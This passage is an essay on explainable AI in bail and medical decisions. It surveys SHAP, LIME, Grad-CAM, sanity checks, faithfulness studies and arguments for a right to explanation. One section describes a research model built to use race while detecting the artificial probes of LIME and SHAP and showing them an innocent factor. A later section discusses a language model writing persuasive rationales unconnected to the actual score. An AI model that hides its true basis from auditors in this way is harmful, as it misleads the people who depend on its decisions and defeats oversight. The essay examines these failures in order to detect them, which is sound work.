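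The numbers also depend on the group a person is compared with. When a model adds up weighted facts that are unrelated to one another, the Shapley value of a fact is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the group's average. In the points score described earlier, a missed hearing is worth two points. If defendants average half a missed hearing each, SHAP gives one point to a man who missed one hearing and minus one to a man who missed none.

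Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because 20 facts form more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually uses a sample of them. It also has to estimate what the model would output without a given fact. Most models can't accept a blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records. A common shortcut treats the facts as unrelated, which can produce a record of an 18-year-old with twenty years of convictions. The network then scores a record unlike any in its training data, and that score goes into the explanation.

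### Colouring the film

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected the score. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method, gives smoother maps by working on one of the network's last layers. In an X-ray network that researchers tested in 2026, this layer held 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 numbers. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the film. Grad-CAM gives each grid A a weight α, which is the average effect on the score of raising that grid's numbers. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

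heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … )

If two patterns have strengths of 3 and 1 in one square, and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the square's value is 1.3 (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2). The software stretches the finished grid over the film and colours it. Nobody has to know what any of the 1,024 patterns is to make the map, and the map does not show it.

### The smallest change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the kind of explanation that the CJEU later suggested for credit scores. It was meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. A program looks for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the real input x but gives a different result, for example by minimising

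d(x, x′) + λ × (f(x′) − t)²

where d measures how much has changed, t is the score needed for the different result, and a large λ forces the program to reach it.

Suppose a court treats a score of 0.50 or more as high risk, and the network gives a 21-year-old 0.62. He would have scored 0.48 if he had missed one fewer hearing, and 0.46 if he were 27. Anyone with access to the network can confirm both statements. He can use the first to challenge his score if the court wrongly recorded a missed hearing. The second may give his lawyer grounds to object that the network gives people higher scores for being young. Whoever writes the explanation chooses which statement to give him, so a court that would rather not discuss age could always cite the missed hearings.

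With X-rays, the smallest change that lowers the score is often a faint speckle that nobody can see.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers at first judged heat maps largely by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them more strictly. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the heat maps at each stage. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

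Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces the score back through the network and drops negative contributions, stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients produced different numbers, but the bird from the original photograph was still visible in its maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers compared the method's maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. In a chest film, such a map might trace the heart and ribs, and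 a radiologist could find it convincing even though it had nothing to do with the network's score.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that a method can fail the test on one kind of image and pass it on another. Its images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, randomizing the final layer's weights changed Grad-CAM maps of apple images considerably, and the old and new maps had a correlation of 0.39. For SmoothGrad, which averages maps from many copies of an image with random noise added, the correlation was 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when they shuffled the labels.

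A hospital can run this test on its own network and discard any method that fails. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

### Different explanations for nearly identical cases

Two patients with almost identical films and the same score should presumably get similar explanations. Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites a 2018 study by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola as evidence that the explanations may be very different. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes earlier work in which researchers changed the heat maps by altering images imperceptibly.

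Some of this instability comes from approximating a complicated function with a simple one. Leonelli attributes all of it to that approximation and argues that no improvement in method can remove it. But some also comes from chance, because LIME greys out patches at random and two runs on the same film can give different answers. Using more altered copies of the film reduces that error but takes more computing time.

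Explanations should also sometimes differ for similar people. The points score adds a point for anyone under 23, so a faithful explanation would mention a defendant's age on the day before his 23rd birthday and not on the day after. A network may have thousands of such thresholds that nobody knows about. A doctor who gets different explanations for two similar films can't tell whether the explanation method is unreliable or the network treats the films differently.

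### Methods that disagree about one case

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction. Among the people interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. A further study of data scientists found that they had no principled way to choose between explanations.

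Different explanations of the same decision can all be correct, as in the example of the missed hearing and the pending charge. The missed hearing adds 20 points on its own, removing it lowers the score by 40, and SHAP gives it a value of 30. SHAP also has several versions, which differ in how they fill in missing facts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that these versions vary considerably in faithfulness and that some can give explanations that contradict established knowledge in the field.

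A software supplier could prevent much of the confusion by stating which question its explanation answers and which people it uses for comparison. A user would still have to know which question matters. For example, a defendant who thinks the court recorded a hearing wrongly needs an explanation that shows what would happen if the court corrected the record.

### A racist model with an innocent explanation

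Some developers may have reasons to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used records from Broward County, Florida, to build a model that rated defendants as high or low risk purely by race. They then modified it so that LIME and SHAP would attribute its ratings to something else. Both tools explain a model by running it on artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. The modified model used race for real defendants and an irrelevant factor for artificial ones. Volkswagen did much the same with diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

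The deception made LIME rank the irrelevant factor as most important for every defendant tested. It worked less well against SHAP but still kept race out of first place in most cases. The researchers found similar results with data on credit and on crime in different communities.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a method meant to defeat this kind of deception, and more realistic artificial records should also make it harder. A regulator could catch this particular model more easily by counting results, as Krishnan recommends, because the model rates every black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low. The experiment matters most for subtler discrimination, where the counts are ambiguous and a company offers a SHAP chart to show that race played no part. The chart cannot prove this if the company had a motive to produce it and nobody else can examine the model.

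### How faithful the explanations are

Explanations with these failures may still contain some information. One way to test this is to remove the facts that an explanation rates as important and measure how much the output changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes two versions of this test for text. One hides the highest-rated words to see whether the prediction changes, and the other keeps only those words to see whether the prediction stays the same.

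*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on models that make quick decisions, including whether a patient's case is an emergency. Hiding the words that LIME or SHAP rated highest changed the output clearly more than hiding random words. Results for images are less encouraging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a benchmark by Hooker and others, who deleted the parts of images that explanation methods rated as important and then retrained the networks. Several of the methods did little better than choosing parts at random.

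Faithfulness also varies between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations on a scale where random ones get about 0 and perfect ones get 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models that predict Californian house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 for models that predict wine quality. A good result in one hospital's tests is therefore weak evidence that the same method will do well on a different task.

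Interpretable models allow a more direct check, because researchers can read the right answer from the model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) ran SHAP and LIME on an interpretable model and compared their rankings of the most important factors overall with the true ranking. With more samples, which take more computing power, SHAP's agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.72 at 25 samples to 0.87 at 500, where 1 means identical rankings. LIME's agreement stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten shared roughly six factors with the true top ten.

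### Whether the network was right

Suppose future methods remove all of these errors, and a perfectly faithful heat map colours the hazy patch at the base of a patient's left lung. The radiologist would know that the patch raised the score, but not whether the network responded to the texture of infected tissue, the edge of an old scar, or grain from the scanner. The map would look the same in all three cases. Rudin complains that these maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking", a line that Hatherley and colleagues quote in their defence of post-hoc explanations.

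The map also doesn't show whether the network was right. In the preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this by training two networks on chest films from one American hospital, then running them on new films from that hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made more than 300,000 decisions about whether a film showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and site. A useful heat map would help someone identify these false alarms.

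The Grad-CAM maps passed the test with random weights, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. But they located disease less accurately than radiologists did. In 57.5% of cases on the Stanford films, the brightest point of the better network's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Other radiologists, who each marked a single point, hit the area in 88.8% of cases.

To see whether a map could warn of an error, the researchers divided the share of its colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of a film and gets 90% of the colour, the result is 1.5. They then measured how well this number separated correct flags from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the better network, they compared it with the network's own confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold:

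| Films from | Colour on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps did not help at the training hospital. In Hanoi they carried some information, but less than the confidence score. A rule fitted at the training hospital to combine the maps with the confidence score did worse in Hanoi than one using confidence alone. At the training hospital, flags with more colour on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the hospitals.

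For this type of network, the map is the network's score spread out over the film, so it does not provide a second opinion. If the negative values are kept, the numbers in the map add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which normally lies in the chest, as it would if the patient were ill.

The measure is crude because it counts colour on a harmless scar as equal to colour on pneumonia. A radiologist might notice more, but the study did not ask any to use the maps. The study also found a serious fault that hospitals can detect without explanations. Using the training hospital's threshold, the better network caught 42% of cases of fluid in the lung tissue at that hospital and under 1% at Stanford. Staff could find and correct this by checking a sample of local films.

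### "Ersatz understanding"

Babic, Gerke and colleagues published the best-known criticism of post-hoc explanations in medicine before most of these tests were done. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) calls such explanations "fool's gold" because the reasons in them need not be the reasons behind the output. Doctors who read them get a false impression that they understand the system better. The article calls this "ersatz understanding".

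Babic and colleagues add that an explanation may change sharply when a few pixels in an image change. They also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake. An investigator who relies on a rough reconstruction may look for the fault in the wrong place, and a medical product can contain several opaque components, each needing its own reconstruction. A simple explanation can also make doctors overconfident. If regulators approved only models that a simple formula can closely approximate, patients might lose the benefit of more accurate ones.

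They would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials, at least of riskier devices. For decisions about fairness, such as which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they prefer interpretable models, even if these are somewhat less accurate. They do not object to researchers using post-hoc explanations to suggest hypotheses or improve a system.

This criticism is most convincing against an explanation that a doctor reads once and cannot check. It applies less well to counterfactual explanations, which show what the network does with a changed input. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users request the output for different inputs, which they present as an alternative to explanation. But a doctor who enters a lower temperature and sees the risk fall has produced a counterfactual explanation.

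### Why an approximation may be enough

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate how a model works, but deny that this makes them worthless. They first argue that a doctor who can predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed has some understanding of the system, even if she knows nothing about its weights. They cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting such changes. Following the philosopher Andrés Páez, they also compare post-hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which help scientists understand the world although they are literally false.

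The comparison with science supports a weaker conclusion. Engineers know they can safely ignore air resistance for a falling hammer but not for a feather. A doctor with a LIME explanation usually doesn't know whether the approximation fails for her patient. LIME can report how well its formula fits, and the comparison would be fairer if software showed this figure beside every explanation. Even an exact explanation can lead to wrong predictions. The defendant who subtracts SHAP's 30 points from 60% expects a risk of 30%, but the network would give him 20%.

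Hatherley and colleagues' second argument is about justification. Suppose a heat map draws a radiologist's attention to the base of the left lung. She looks again, recognises pneumonia and connects it with the patient's fever. These facts justify her decision to treat him, whatever the network responded to. Hatherley and colleagues think doctors should combine such evidence with information about how reliable the system is and who built it.

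This argument works, but the justification comes from what the radiologist saw for herself. The map showed her where to look, and in the earlier example the same kind of map led her to mistake a harmless scar for pneumonia. Finding out whether such maps do more good than harm requires experiments with doctors.

Hatherley and colleagues also object to a double standard. Human experts give explanations that are biased, overconfident and often unlike the process that produced their judgment, yet hospitals rely on them. The neonatal nurses' lists of cues were also reconstructions, and they deserved trust because researchers confirmed them with other nurses at another hospital. A post-hoc explanation can meet the same standard if someone tests it as a hypothesis. Oh (2024), in *Position*, similarly defends post-hoc methods in scientific research, provided that empirical validation limits what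 researchers conclude from them.

### Which uses survive

Debugging is the most defensible use of explanations produced after the decision, because engineers can test what an explanation suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified about 94% of the test messages correctly. Their explanation method, LIME, indicated that the program was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer can check LIME's explanation by removing the words and running the test again, which takes an afternoon at most if the explanation was wrong.

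Debugging with explanations will not find every shortcut. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a 2022 study by Adebayo and others that found post-hoc methods may fail to reveal shortcuts nobody suspects. A heat map can expose a mark in the corner because the mark lies outside the lungs, but it is much less likely to expose scanner grain that lies over them. Heat maps that show no problem therefore cannot replace testing the network at another hospital.

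Counterfactual explanations also remain useful for answering narrow questions, such as what the result would have been with a corrected record. Leonelli objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This objection is fair for LIME, but it doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, because anyone with access to the model can check them against it directly.

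Post-hoc explanations should not be used as evidence that a particular output is correct. They cannot show that a model doesn't discriminate, at least when its owner supplies them. They also cannot prove why the model made a particular decision. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and a list of factors produced by LIME would not provide one if it missed several of the main factors. The customer who received the list could not tell that anything was missing.

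An exact SHAP list would be more accurate. It would show the defendant that his missed hearing counted for 30 points and his pending charge for 20. But it would not explain why the two facts together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, or whether a judge should keep him in jail because of it.

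## The view that the person affected is owed reasons

Suppose tests showed that a release score predicted missed hearings better than any judge. A defendant could accept this and still object that nobody would tell him why he was in jail. His complaint is about how the court has treated him, so greater accuracy would not resolve it. Philosophers who take such complaints seriously disagree about what he is owed. Some of their arguments support giving him an explanation of the decision in his case, while others mostly support giving him information about the system.

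### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, thinks opaque algorithms can put people in a position similar to Josef K.'s in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The state arrests K. and kills him a year later without ever telling him the charge. One of her examples of such an algorithm is IMPACT, a complicated and secret model that Washington, D.C., used to rate its teachers. The city used the ratings in deciding whom to fire, and teachers could find no one to explain the dismissals.

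Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that have authority over them, such as courts and welfare offices.

A right to explanation would burden these institutions, so she has to show that nothing less burdensome, such as giving people some evidence that a decision was unfair, would be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and would not know what the test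 was supposed to measure or whether it did so.

Vredenburgh has in mind an explanation of the rule and the reasons for having it, which usually leaves out the motives or calculations behind an individual decision. Her example is an Australian government program that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, so someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. If that person had claimed benefits while out of work, the program would demand money back. Once she knows about the averaging, she can refute the demand with her payslips, without learning anything else about how the program produced it.

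People also need help to use such information, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers.

Vredenburgh's proposal is less convincing for a large neural network, which has no rule as simple as the Australian one. She suggests that an institution could keep using a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate it. Rudin criticises such explanations, and if the rules misdescribe a defendant's case, he may prepare his appeal against a rule that had no effect on him. Vredenburgh accepts that some models will resist accurate description, and says the answer then depends on the stakes. Where a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the right to an explanation forbids opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to comply, which would probably exclude an opaque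 release score. Where a decision hands out benefits, rougher explanations may be enough, provided that all the competitors are equally well placed.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The Australian case partly supports them, because the claimants most needed the government to stop averaging their incomes. Vredenburgh herself says that an explanation is useless to someone who cannot appeal. But claimants who did not know about the averaging would not have known to ask the government to stop it.

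### Being able to plan

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job. It is fair and more reliable than any committee, and rejected applicants can ask a person for a second opinion, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to take an extra mathematics course, stay in the student union or study abroad. Vaassen thinks that even though GOV-1 makes no mistakes about her, it undermines her autonomy, by which he means her ability to shape her life according to her own goals.

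The remedy is information about how the system behaves. The student needs to know, years before she applies, which changes to an application reliably change the result. Researchers can often discover this by running the program on many different applications, without understanding its weights. Accuracy figures would not help her, and an explanation sent with the rejection letter would help only if she applied again. Vaassen also doubts that one "smallest change" will suit everybody. One mortgage applicant may find it easy to change jobs but impossible to move house, while another may find the opposite.

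If applicants know what GOV-1 selects for, some will acquire those things without becoming better candidates. Vredenburgh tries to prevent this by having institutions tell people the rules they apply and what generally causes the outcome they want, such as loan repayment. But a model may select for something else. An applicant who followed sound advice about becoming a good official could still fail if GOV-1 happened to select for having studied abroad.

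The argument from planning applies to some decisions much better than others. A patient cannot change their chest X-ray, and a 21-year-old defendant cannot change his age. But the defendant could use the information about missed hearings to make sure he attends the next one. Lara Sánchez (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, even appeals to autonomy to defend opaque systems.

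### Power that the public can check

Vredenburgh and Vaassen focus on the person who receives the decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. AI lets fewer people exercise more power. The head of the company behind COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, could tell its engineers to prefer one definition of fairness over another, which could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have changed so many decisions without going through legislatures or courts.

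Lazar argues that such power needs more than good results to be acceptable. The people who hold it must also follow rules that limit it and have the right to exercise it, typically granted by a democratic process. He asks the reader to imagine a state with just aims whose citizens could never find out whether it met these two conditions, and he thinks such a state could not meet them. From this he derives a publicity requirement, that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority.

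One could object that a secretive government would be legitimate if it followed every rule, even though its citizens couldn't tell. Lazar answers that the rules exist partly to restore equality between officials and everyone else. Citizens who cannot check whether officials obey the rules have no power over them in return.

This argument mostly requires information about the system, such as who authorised it, what it is for and whether it treats like cases alike. However, Lazar's rules include due process, which lets a person facing an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence, so a court could not meet his requirements by publishing statistics alone. If the explanation is owed to the public, a defendant presumably cannot waive it by signing a form.

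### Decisions that patients share

The argument that most clearly requires explaining the individual decision comes from medicine. In a 2023 article on black-box medical decisions, which Buijsman quotes, Chan argues that doctors cannot treat patients effectively or respect their dignity and autonomy unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommendation. The problem arises in Holm's example of a woman whose doctor cannot say why a system recommends removing both her breasts.

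*"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) adds a case in which patients compete. When a hospital has one liver and two patients who need it, accurately predicting who will benefit most helps it save more years of life. But the patient who does not get the liver can ask whether the procedure was fair. Rueda and colleagues argue that an unexplained ranking threatens accountability, transparency and the avoidance of bias, so it cannot be procedurally fair, however well it predicts survival.

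In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues take the opposite side on a decision at least as serious, whether to stop treatment that keeps a patient alive. They acknowledge that secrecy about the real reasons often contributes to disputes between doctors and families, but they think greater accuracy may sometimes outweigh the loss of transparency. A patient with a more accurate forecast can make a choice that better fits her values, so an opaque model may increase her autonomy in one way while reducing it in another. This is a good reply to the claim that respect for autonomy always favours the explainable model, but it is weaker in the liver case because the hospital makes that choice.

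Buijsman proposes to avoid the conflict by having people make the decisions for which reasons are owed. He describes a health insurer whose program pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who decide without the program's help. Customers whose claims it pays have nothing to dispute, and every customer with a rejected claim can get reasons from the employee who rejected it. Another system, for sepsis, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis by citing the test results.

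A court could copy the insurer by releasing low-scoring defendants at once and giving everyone else a full hearing before a judge who had not seen the score. The judge would still know that the defendant had not scored low enough for immediate release. The insurer handles this problem by telling its employees that the remaining claims are complicated cases that need human attention, and it ends up paying a sizeable share of them. A judge might be more wary of a defendant accused of violence than the employees are of a complicated claim.

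### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

These arguments imply that a high probability can fail to justify a decision. A well-known thought experiment in legal philosophy tests this idea, and the Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* applies it to opaque models. A hundred prisoners are in a yard, and 99 of them attack a guard. The other takes no part, but nobody can identify him. If a prosecutor charges one of the hundred at random, there is a 99% chance that prisoner is guilty. Most philosophers who have discussed the case think a court should not convict him.

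The risk of error alone cannot be the reason. If the court convicted all hundred prisoners, it would make one mistake. Convicting a hundred people on the word of eyewitnesses who were right 95% of the time would result in five mistakes, yet courts do convict on eyewitness testimony. The Prindle Institute suggests that a witness provides direct evidence, which makes guilt certain, whereas presence in the yard is only circumstantial evidence. This explanation fails because witnesses make mistakes and courts often convict on circumstantial evidence such as fingerprints.

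Other philosophers have found better explanations. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a person should be causally connected to what that person did. A witness accuses a prisoner because she saw him hit the guard, but the figure of 99% has no such connection to him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that the two kinds of evidence differ because, if the prisoner were innocent, the witness would probably not have accused him, while the statistics would have been almost the same. They add a practical point, similar to Vredenburgh's, that if being in the yard were enough for a conviction, a prisoner who found himself there would gain nothing by staying out of the riot.

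David Papineau, whom the Prindle Institute mentions as a dissenter, thinks the court should convict. Someone who agrees with him can point out that an innocent person is safer under the 99% rule than under the eyewitness rule, and that acquitting everyone frees 99 attackers. Supporters also cite DNA evidence, which experts report as a probability and courts accept. But a DNA match is causally connected to the suspect if he left the sample, and he would probably not have matched if someone else had left it, so the use of DNA does not show that courts accept bare statistics.

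The same distinction applies to two networks that read chest X-rays equally accurately. One responds to haze in the lungs, which the disease causes, so its score would probably have been lower if the patient were well. The other responds to the hospital's mark, which would have been there anyway. The Prindle Institute mentions a real system for diagnosing tuberculosis, designed at Stanford, that used the type of X-ray machine as a clue. A patient could reasonably reject "we scanned you with that machine" as a reason for her diagnosis, and she could not tell from the accuracy figure alone whether it was the reason.

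The Prindle Institute's conclusion that law and medicine must not use opaque AI at all goes too far for medicine. If 99 of every 100 people scanned on one machine had tuberculosis, a doctor who learned that her patient had been scanned on it should order a laboratory test immediately. She might even start treatment before the result, since treating a healthy person is a mistake but, unlike a criminal conviction, does not accuse him of anything.

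Pretrial release is harder to classify. The judge is predicting what a defendant will do, so no evidence can yet have a causal connection to the act. Every forecast, including the judge's own, relies on how other people have behaved. But some of the facts behind a forecast are the defendant's own actions, such as missing a hearing, and others are traits he did not choose, such as his age. If the score is opaque, a defendant who is jailed cannot tell which kind of fact led to the decision.

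### Hunches and opinions

Even if a defendant is owed reasons, the judge may not find hers until after she has decided. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described working this way in a 1929 article. In a difficult case, he studied all the material, thought it over, and then waited for a hunch about the right result. He worked out the orderly reasoning later, when he wrote the opinion. He saw no fault in this, because he thought good judges generally decided the same way.

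Defenders of such opinions separate how someone reaches a conclusion from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists judge the structure by experiments that anyone can repeat, not by the dream. Similarly, readers can assess a judicial opinion without knowing what went through the judge's mind. They can check whether the facts it relies on are in the record, whether the judge describes earlier cases accurately, and whether the conclusion follows.

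Having to write an opinion can also change the decision. Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning they cannot find acceptable reasons for the decision they had reached, and so they reconsider it. The search for reasons then comes after the hunch but before the final decision, and affects it.

### What experiments on judges have found

Judges' hunches are often wrong in predictable ways. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges a set of problems. In one, a barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly one time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of coming loose, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance. The judges had to estimate the probability that carelessness caused the accident.

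Out of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of these would come loose. They would secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those would come loose. The chance that a loose barrel was secured carelessly is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Roughly 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. About as many chose 76 to 100%, probably because the 90% was so prominent.

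In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), the same three researchers gave Florida trial judges three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people say ten. On average, the judges got 1.23 of the three puzzles right. One of the researchers' recommendations was that judges write opinions more often, because writing might make them examine their first impressions.

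Written reasons can also conceal what influenced a judge. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied which way an earlier case pointed and, although it had no legal relevance, how sympathetic the defendant was. The earlier case had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the more and less sympathetic defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the earlier case and questions of policy, and did not mention the defendant's character.

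Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li describe similar behaviour among Chinese judges in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019). Legally irrelevant facts influenced the judges, who then found conventional legal arguments for the results.

The American experiment had a small sample of 32 judges, and it does not show how large the gap would have been if nobody had asked for reasons. Writing reasons may reduce a bias and also disguise what is left of it. The experiment does show that a reader could have examined every opinion, found each one legally acceptable, and never suspected the gap, which was revealed only by comparing the two groups of judges.

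### An AI that decides first and argues afterwards

A developer could build an AI system on Hutcheson's model by having an opaque network score the defendant and a language model then write an opinion supporting the score. The distinction between reaching a conclusion and justifying it seems to apply equally well to this system. If the opinion cites real facts and the right law, a reader can check it just as she would check a judge's.

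The parallel fails when someone uses the opinion to predict the next case. Suppose the network gives a 21-year-old who has missed two hearings a high score of 0.62, mostly because of his age. The reason given in the opinion is that the court cannot rely on a man who has missed two hearings. The next defendant is 40 and has also missed two hearings, so his lawyer expects the same result, but he scores 0.35. The first opinion may have been a good argument for detention, but it was no use for predicting the network's scores. It would also mislead the 21-year-old, who might attend every hearing for a year and be surprised at how little his score fell.

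The reasons people give can mislead in the same way. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell families that further treatment is futile when the main reason for stopping it is cost. A family that believes this will look for a second opinion on the patient's chances, when the useful question would have been whether another hospital could pay for the bed.

Legal systems partly correct for this by holding judges to their reasons. A judge who detains one man for missing two hearings and releases another with the same record can expect the first man's lawyer to ask why. Her stated reason commits her, even if she came up with it after deciding. A court could hold software to its stated reasons in a similar way, by changing the defendant's age, keeping the missed hearings the same, and running the network again. If the score fell sharply, the opinion would have left out something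 important, and the court should not adopt it.

The court could also ask the language model to argue for the opposite result. A capable model will often write a respectable opinion for either side, and when it does, the first opinion is little evidence that the score was right. A judge may still read the opinion, check its facts and law, and decide that she agrees, in which case the defendant has reasons from someone who stands by them.

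### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Critics of demands for explanation point out that nobody asks judges or doctors for a full account of what happened in their brains. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in 2019 that it would be a double standard to ask for one from machines. Vaassen illustrates their point with a hiring committee, which may say that a candidate's references were unconvincing or that she lacks experience. These explanations describe what the committee believed and wanted, not what happened in its members' neurons. Holding AI to the same standard would mean asking for explanations at a similar level. Prince and colleagues, like Hatherley and colleagues, say that doctors' explanations may be rationales composed afterwards.

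Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that a stricter standard for algorithms is justified in some situations, such as automated transport. Two differences between machines and people support their conclusion. People know from experience what usually influences other people, so a candidate can learn a good deal from even a brief reason given by a committee. The same reason from a network could hide the network's dependence on the make of a scanner, which few people would think to ask about. An algorithm can also affect many more people, whereas a judge with an odd prejudice affects only the defendants in her own courtroom, who may get a different judge on appeal.

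However, the arguments for a right to explanation do not depend on a double standard. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, and Vaassen says that human decisions can threaten a person's autonomy in the same way as algorithmic ones. In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen defend the "symmetry thesis" that a right to explanation has the same moral grounds whether a person or a machine decides.

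The same grounds for demanding reasons can justify different demands on people and machines, because what is hidden in their decisions differs, and so do the tests we can run. Vaassen notes that a committee may reject candidates with foreign-sounding names without any member intending to, so an account of what its members believed and wanted would miss the cause. Researchers have to look for such a bias across many human decisions, as Spamann and Klöhn did. A court can look for it in a network's decision about one person by changing the name on the file and running the program again, but it cannot make a judge forget a defendant and decide the case afresh with one fact altered. It is therefore sometimes reasonable to demand more from a machine than a judge could provide, simply because the extra check takes little effort.

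## Different explanations for different people and situations

Rerunning a program with one fact changed takes little effort, but a judge with thirty bail hearings that morning will seldom do it, and most defendants would not know how. A defence lawyer, however, might find it more useful than anything else the court could offer. Because of differences like these, some researchers deny that everyone should get the same explanation. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, report that the field increasingly sees explainability as dependent on context, audience and purpose, and less as a single property that engineers can measure and maximise. On this view, error rates, readable formulas and counterfactual explanations are compatible, because they help people with different questions.

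### Choosing an explanation in three steps

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, turn this view into a method:

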